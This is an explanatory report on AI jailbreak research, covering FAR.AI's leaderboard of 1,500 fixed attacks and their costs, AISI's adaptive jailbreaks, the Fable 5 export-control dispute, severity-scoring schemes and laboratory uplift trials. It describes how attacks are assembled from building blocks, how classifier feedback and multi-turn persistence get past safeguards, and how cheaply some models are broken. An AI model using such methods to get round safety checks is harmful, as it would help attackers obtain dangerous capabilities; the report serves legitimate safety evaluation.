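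The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that every commercial model is one of them. A filter can also refuse everything it can't interpret, though it will then raise more false alarms. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter outside the model, without access to its internal workings, can't guarantee safety. The probes and activation classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI now use do have that access, so this particular proof doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they work either. Neither theorem estimates how much effort an attack on a real model would take, and measuring that requires an experiment.

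### Fifteen hundred prepared attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that price for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested the newest flagship models of four companies through the interfaces the companies sell to software developers. The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500 by hand.

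The team tried every attack on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, it began with eight harmful requests per subject and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then tested those that passed again on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one subject.

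| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked. The expert outperformed random search mostly at weak points that random search had also exposed, so the models ranked the same with either method.

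The dollar figures are lower than what a criminal starting from nothing would pay, because they cover the use of the model but not building FAR.AI's toolkit or replacing banned accounts. The $58 average is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, some of which are near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who stops at the first proven jailbreak, correcting for the near-copies. In subjects where the team had found jailbreaks, that attacker would spend between $102 and $206 per subject on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are still trivial sums for anyone planning a serious attack.

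Biology is an important exception. In FAR.AI's technical results, neither the random nor the expert attacks included a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Grok's previous version had ten, so its developer appears to have fixed that weakness while leaving others open. The modelled cost for biology is over $14,200 for all four models. These results contradict FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in "every domain we tested".

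A model may have given some harmful answers about biology even when the result fell short of 75%. Someone with a particular plan needs only the answers relevant to that plan. On the other hand, the team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but didn't directly test whether they were accurate, so some successful jailbreaks may have produced instructions that don't work.

### How much do zero successes prove?

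If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,500 attacks, that chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.2%. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 attacks of this kind would work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

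The true limit is a little weaker because the 500 expert attacks were chosen deliberately, not at random. The 1,000 random attacks limit the success rate to about 0.3%. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, that rate would still mean over 300,000 working jailbreaks. The result is compatible with that many existing, though a random searcher would need more than 300 attempts on average to find one.

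The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and again found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. It therefore reflects how hard the team searched, and the actual cost of breaking the models could be just above it or far higher.

The scoring also missed some successful attacks. Three automated judges decided whether each answer was harmful, and a human check of 600 responses found that they had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score only about 62% on average, and the team wouldn't count it as universal. The 200 checked responses from earlier Claude and GPT models included no real jailbreaks, so the miss rate for those two families is unknown. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this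 doesn't change the ranking.

The largest gap is that all 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, which cost more to run but which the team considers particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body whose testers had broken GPT-5.6 Sol, described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. The 0.3% limit on the success rate of fixed attacks doesn't apply to such a technique.

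### The same model under a different attack

AISI has a long record of bypassing safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about his work for the institute, reported a 100% success rate across leading models, although companies' dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that testers could still bypass every system in some way, but needed more time than before to find a universal jailbreak.

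Jailbreaks for some recent models still take little time to develop. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how effective the final version was.

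OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol contains AISI's findings on that model, which look very different from FAR.AI's.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the safeguards | That of an ordinary customer | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier verdicts |
| Method | 1,500 attacks, fixed in advance | Several rounds, with OpenAI making fixes between them |
| Subjects with reported results | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, cyber | Cyber |
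| Setting | Chat | Included long tasks carried out by an agent |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

AISI's testers could see how the classifier's verdict changed after each attempt, while a criminal would normally see only a refusal. This feedback makes learning much faster, so an outsider would probably need more hours than AISI did. But outsiders can keep trying for months, and there are far more of them. The findings also concern cyberattacks, so they don't show how well the model's biological safeguards would have held up.

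Timing also explains part of the difference. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the system in the week of 13 July, when it already had those fixes. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI had also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI had found one in a version of that model in only six hours. Fixed attacks therefore failed on two OpenAI models where skilled testers with better information had succeeded. A perfect score on the leaderboard is good evidence that a model resists low-effort, widely available attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist a well-resourced attacker who can learn from failures.

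Developers can often block a jailbreak once they know about it. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for jailbreaks automatically. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak it found solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, against 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. This test did not measure how well the safeguards would block new jailbreaks.

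Developers can't fix jailbreaks that nobody reports to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that reporting channels differ from company to company and that confidentiality agreements suppress public disclosure. Some researchers may be afraid to report a jailbreak because looking for one violates the developer's terms of use. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he knows the process well and also has a stake in improving it. If he is right, people have found more jailbreaks than have been published.

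### When attackers can choose the model

The differences between companies seem to come mostly from how much work they put into safeguards. Davies says dedicated engineering has made attacks harder, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest results in its test to more than a year of work on layered defences. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against these attacks in their products.

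Until less protected models catch up, an attacker can look for the weakest one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several more, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on the least protected model within reach. An average across companies would hide this. If three models cost $14,200 each to break and a fourth costs $58, the average is over $10,000, even though an attacker needs to spend only $58.

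That reasoning holds only if a person whom GPT-5.6 Sol refuses can get the same help from a poorly guarded model. If the other model is less capable, Sol's safeguards still restrict access to help that only Sol can give, and they matter most in the months before a competitor with weaker safeguards catches up.

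## What does a successful jailbreak prove?

In June 2026 the United States government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model already in public use, because of one jailbreak. A month later, Fable 5 was one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Officials, Anthropic and outside security experts disagreed about what the jailbreak had shown, partly because there was no accepted way to measure a jailbreak's severity.

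### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic described Fable's abilities as similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because it judged the model too good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The safeguards on Fable 5 were therefore meant to keep the public from using an ability that Anthropic considered dangerous.

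Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards within days. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that they used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the tests.

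The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models. The ban covered people living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan calls this the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

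Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter tuned to one technique. The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it flags harmless requests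 more often during ordinary coding.

### The government's reasons

In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, because he could have named a risk without giving evidence for it.

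David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller defence on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the flaw.

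Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one complained of the company's "recklessness" and blamed the controls on its reaction to the government's concerns. On this account, the problem was both the jailbreak and a developer that didn't seem willing to fix it.

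People close to Anthropic describe the day differently. One told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Another told Axios that the administration had already told the company controls were coming when Amodei spoke with it. If so, a refusal in that conversation can't have provoked the decision, although there may have been other conversations. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost all of the public record was secondhand and that much of it came from parties with an interest in how people understood the episode.

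The most alarming report has some of the weakest evidence. Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor couldn't determine how officials came to suspect this, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Proof that a hostile group was using the method would have greatly strengthened the case for quick action.

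The government has a better argument that doesn't depend on this rumour. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded the level of capability Mythos had reached. By that reasoning, the urgency of fixing a jailbreak depends on what the model can do, so what the Amazon researchers extracted matters less than what a better jailbreak might extract later.

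The argument justifies a shutdown, though, only if there is reason to think that the method, or a slight variation on it, would also unlock more dangerous abilities. The government has not published such evidence, and Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

### What Anthropic and the outside experts said

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the directive. In a demonstration the company had seen, the method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too, without any jailbreak. It also warned that recalling models over flaws of this kind would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

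In its post of 30 June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic also said that three less capable models, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find those flaws too. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

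The demonstration exploit code, which the first statement didn't mention, is the most awkward detail for Anthropic. The company later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and it put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category it expects to block. It still regards the jailbreak as minor, its term for jailbreaks that mostly get through harmless requests in the safety margin and sometimes ambiguous ones. That description fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code, even if a cheaper model could have written the code.

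Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, looked at the flaw after Anthropic approached her. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy, which supports the government's view, but thought Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighed any risk of attackers using the technique.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current and former heads of security. The signatories argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models had similar abilities. They called Mythos-class models "quite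 good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Stamos was more guarded when he spoke to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, and said it did really well at writing working exploits. He also blamed Anthropic for some of the alarm, because it had presented Mythos as spectacularly better than everything else. His remarks give the government's position some support, because if Mythos stands out at writing exploits, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would be serious. However, nobody has shown that Amazon's jailbreak did this.

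Several of the central claims still rest on one side's word:

| Claim | Who makes it | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Sacks and Anthropic | Moussouris found the jailbreak easy |
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic, from its own tests | The open letter makes a similar claim |
| Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration | Anthropic only | |
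| The new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases | Anthropic only | CAISI reviewed the safeguards |
| CAISI considers the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, on CAISI's behalf | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks | People close to Anthropic describe a different sequence |
| A China-linked group had used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources | Anthropic says officials never raised it |

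The end of the controls didn't settle the argument. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He could argue that the new classifier was the fix officials had wanted all along. Anthropic could reply that it had spent two weeks blocking something harmless and had made its product more annoying for programmers.

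### How much one jailbreak reveals

A jailbreak may be only weak evidence that the safeguards are bad and still be very useful to an attacker.

Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that draw out some cyber information in specific circumstances. If so, finding one reveals little about how well a particular model is guarded. Suppose, using invented percentages, that testers can find a narrow jailbreak within a week in every badly guarded model and in 95% of well-guarded ones. Finding one then raises the odds that a model is badly guarded by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Suppose also that a low-effort search finds a universal jailbreak in 90% of badly guarded models and 5% of well-guarded ones. Finding one of those multiplies the odds by 18, which illustrates why researchers pay so much attention to universal jailbreaks.

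Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* can't show how the June version would have fared, because FAR.AI tested the model in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

Gleave argues that more limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields, and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. A jailbreak that only produces a working attack on one brand of hospital software would count as narrow, but it could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model. Comparing the two requires assessing what each would let an attacker do.

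### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic published a first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after consulting Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Both schemes cover only cyberattacks, so neither applies to a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen.

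Each scheme has four axes, and the most important is capability gain. It measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, including other AI models. Anthropic gives the top score, a four, to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the answers are good and it takes an expert to pick them out. A zero on this axis ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

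The Forum scores every axis from zero to three. A jailbreak gets three for capability gain if it leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Help with flooding a website with traffic until it stops working would usually get zero, because criminals can already buy that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

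Breadth, which the Forum calls capability scope, is the range of tasks on which the same method works. Anthropic gives a score of zero to a method that works on only one vulnerability. The Forum gives a score of three to a method that can unlock at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software, without being redesigned. Breadth matters because most cyberattacks have several steps, and an attacker whose jailbreak works on only one step has to complete the others without it.

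Anthropic calls the next axis ease of weaponization, and the Forum calls it ease of deployment. It covers the effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Anthropic counts only skill with language models here, because it counts hacking expertise under capability gain. On the Forum's scale, a method scores zero if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort.

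The remaining axis is how easily an attacker could discover the method. Both schemes give the highest score to a method that anyone can look up. Anthropic gives zero to a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, and the Forum gives zero if finding it requires a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure. This score can change quickly. Journalists described Amazon's method within days, which would have given it the highest score on this axis, however little use it was.

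Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is severe, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with others. This rule stops a company from lowering an embarrassing total. It does less to restrain the most important judgement, the score for capability gain, because a company that gives its own model's jailbreak a zero there never adds up the scores.

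### The same answer in 2021 and 2026

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate why capability gain matters. Log4Shell was a real vulnerability in free software that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could. Capability gain would be high, because the attacker would have gained a way into a large part of the world's computer systems. The method would score zero for breadth if it could find only that flaw. But Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the final level, even if the method that found it is narrow or unreliable.

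If somebody jailbroke a present-day model and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The attacker's alternatives have changed, although the model has done the same thing in both cases.

The principle is sensible, and it resembles the exemption in California's law for information that the public can already get elsewhere. But a jailbreak's score can fall without the danger falling. Log4Shell became less useful to attackers largely because defenders had years to repair their systems. Suppose instead that in June only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, and in August an open-weight model can find it too. The score of a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in Fable 5 would drop to zero in August, even though more people could then find such flaws and defenders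 would have repaired hardly any of them. Anthropic would be right to treat fixing the jailbreak as less urgent, but a bank would be seriously mistaken to take the lower score as a sign that its own systems were safer.

Poorly guarded models have the same effect on the baseline, because the Forum counts language models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives. If a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is as cheap as FAR.AI found, an attacker can use almost all of Grok 4.5's abilities, so a jailbreak that unlocks one of those abilities in another model deserves a low score.

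### What a single prompt adds

In both schemes, working on a single prompt raises only a jailbreak's score for ease of use. Under Anthropic's outline of 30 June, a jailbreak scores high on that axis if it works on one prompt, or on the first or second try, and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. If the Forum's four scores were simply added up, going from zero to three on this axis would add three points out of 12. But that rise would make no difference to a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new, because the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other three scores.

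In one hypothetical jailbreak, a single message gets a model to point out a bug that a free scanner would also have found. In another, an expert spends a week and 200 messages getting a model to write an attack on a power station's control software that no other tool could produce. The second jailbreak could lead to a billion dollars of damage, even though the first would make a better headline.

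A jailbreak that needs only one prompt is frightening if the capability gain is also high. Anyone who can copy and paste could then repeat the expert's result, and the number of people able to carry out the attack might grow from a handful to thousands.

According to the published descriptions, Amazon's jailbreak was easy to use and soon easy to look up. It worked on several vulnerabilities, so it would probably get some credit for breadth. But if Anthropic's tests are right, it would be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. If those tests missed one vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find, the other three scores would count in full, and the rating might rise by several levels. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison of its own model with weaker ones.

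Anthropic also drafted its scale after the dispute, and its own incident rates favorably on it, which may make some readers suspicious. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's version strikingly similar, but Anthropic helped found the Forum, so that version isn't fully independent confirmation. Comparing a jailbreak with the attacker's alternatives is still the right idea, but the comparison would be more convincing if CAISI or another outside body ran it and published the results.

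### When success rates exaggerate

Most research on jailbreaks reports a success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Early studies often counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if the reply was vague or useless.

Souly and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by averaging two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the reply is and one for how convincing it is. A reply that agrees to help but offers only generalities might get 0.2 for being specific and 0.4 for being convincing, for a score of 0.3. A cruder grader would have recorded the same reply as a complete success. Souly and colleagues found that earlier evaluation methods had often overstated how well jailbreaks worked,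 and that jailbreaks which were better at overcoming a model's refusals tended to make it less capable.

A jailbroken model's answer can be convincing but wrong, and testing whether instructions for a weapon work is dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbreaking them. All the jailbreaks they tried got the models to do mathematics again, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An attacker whose model has lost that much ability may get fluent instructions that don't work, and a novice might not be able to tell.

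More recent tests have better graders. Scale AI's *Fortress* uses over 1,000 hostile prompts written by experts, each with its own scoring guide. A panel of AI judges grades the responses, instead of a search for telltale phrases. The test also pairs every hostile prompt with a harmless one, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. But stricter graders can miss real jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's judges did.

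Some jailbreaks cost a model almost no ability, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so testers have to measure the loss for each method.

A jailbreak's success rate can greatly overstate how much it helps an attacker. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to answer 80 of 100 harmful requests, for a success rate of 80%. A strict grader finds 50 of the answers specific enough to use, and experts judge 20 of those correct. If the attacker could have got 15 of the correct answers from a search engine or a weaker model, the jailbreak has added useful answers to only 5% of the requests. Those five answers could still be enough for a disaster if they cover the steps where the attacker was stuck.

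### When success rates reassure too much

Tests can also make models look safer than they are. A standard test often sends each harmful request once and records whether the model refuses. A real attacker can rephrase a refused request, ask a follow-up question or try again the next day. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study by Cisco researchers, compared single-prompt attacks with longer conversations on eight open-weight models. The multi-turn attacks succeeded about 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single prompts.

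Cisco's percentages can't be applied to commercial models protected by classifiers, but the general pattern probably can. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI testing company Gray Swan found in December 2026 that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Kumari writes in *Explained* that a method Microsoft had identified earlier could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

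Public rankings may not capture some of this. In December 2026, the company Artificial Analysis launched an index that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five tests checks whether models keep refusing when attacked with common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A model that does well on this test may still comply when an attacker is more patient or uses an uncommon technique, and a buyer can't learn from a refusal rate how much harm would follow.

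The harm also depends on what the model can access, as with the instruction to free up disk space. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone.

Persistence makes jailbreaks more dangerous, but it doesn't support the claim that a single prompt could cause a catastrophe. An attack that needs 20 messages gives the developer 20 chances to notice it, and it isn't one prompt by the definition used here. Microsoft's "one-prompt attack" of February 2026 doesn't support the claim either, because the researchers used the prompt to retrain a model rather than just typing it into one.

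## Could one chatbot answer give someone a mass-casualty weapon?

Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would probably need far more than 20 messages. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, help novices do laboratory work. Participants with access to LLMs each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over eight weeks. Four of those 77 people completed the core tasks, which covered only part of what an attack would involve.

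### Five stages of an attack

A biological or chemical attack has roughly five stages. The attacker has to plan it, obtain the materials, learn to handle them, produce enough of the weapon, and deliver it in a state that still harms people. A failure at any stage can end the project.

Text helps most with planning. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, says a model can retrieve obscure facts and connect ideas from different fields faster than any literature search. She thinks a model also helps substantially with sourcing materials. But a chatbot can't provide the materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. In 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

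The later stages are mostly physical and depend on equipment and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe what healthy cells look like, but a novice still has to recognise them. Production and delivery also bring engineering problems. For instance, a chemical weapon can't reproduce, so its maker needs enough of it to harm every victim directly.

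One long answer could in principle contain instructions for every stage, but it couldn't diagnose a failure that hasn't happened yet. When an experiment goes wrong, the novice has to find out why, and what to ask next depends on the result. So help over weeks or months is a more realistic worry than one reply.

A model can give users information they didn't know to ask for. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that a chatbot he was testing had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts in the same report said an attack would still take significant expertise.

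A single answer could be decisive for someone who already had the skill, the materials and a place to work, but lacked only one piece of knowledge. Such people are much rarer than people who can use a chatbot, but also more dangerous.

Olvera points out that if a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the project has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If a model made one of those steps certain, the chance would rise only to about 1.6%. A team of specialists with a 90% chance at each step would succeed almost half the time without AI (0.9^7 ≈ 48%). Olvera concludes that help with some steps leaves an unskilled person's odds extremely low. That seems right if the help is confined to a few steps, but raising all seven from 50% to 71% would increase the overall chance to about 9%.

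### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested how much models help with the hands-on stage. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the comparison was not mainly a test of safeguards.

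The participants all had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They received goals without instructions and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

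Four of the 77 people who had AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

The model group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models found the models less helpful as the weeks went on.

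### What the interval allows

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. Given their data and assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

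Suppose 20% of novices could complete some task with the internet alone. The central estimate implies that about 28% could do it with a model. The bottom of the interval implies 15%, which would mean the model hindered them, perhaps by giving bad advice, and the top implies 52%. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gave novices no help. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they or their advisers expected. The trial does make a very large average gain unlikely for similar people using the same models on the same tasks.

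The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants didn't have to build a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the separate tasks they practised into one project. It was harder in others, because they couldn't study outside the sessions, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

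### When the advice was wrong

Models were already very good at written biology questions when the trial began. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The chat records suggest that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, which no text could give them, only partly explains the trial's result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of those records by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often recommended the wrong supplies for assembling DNA, an error that a novice had little chance of spotting. Newer models can correct wrong advice even if they can't fix a novice's clumsiness, and SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models gave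 more accurate advice. The 1.42 figure may therefore already be too low.

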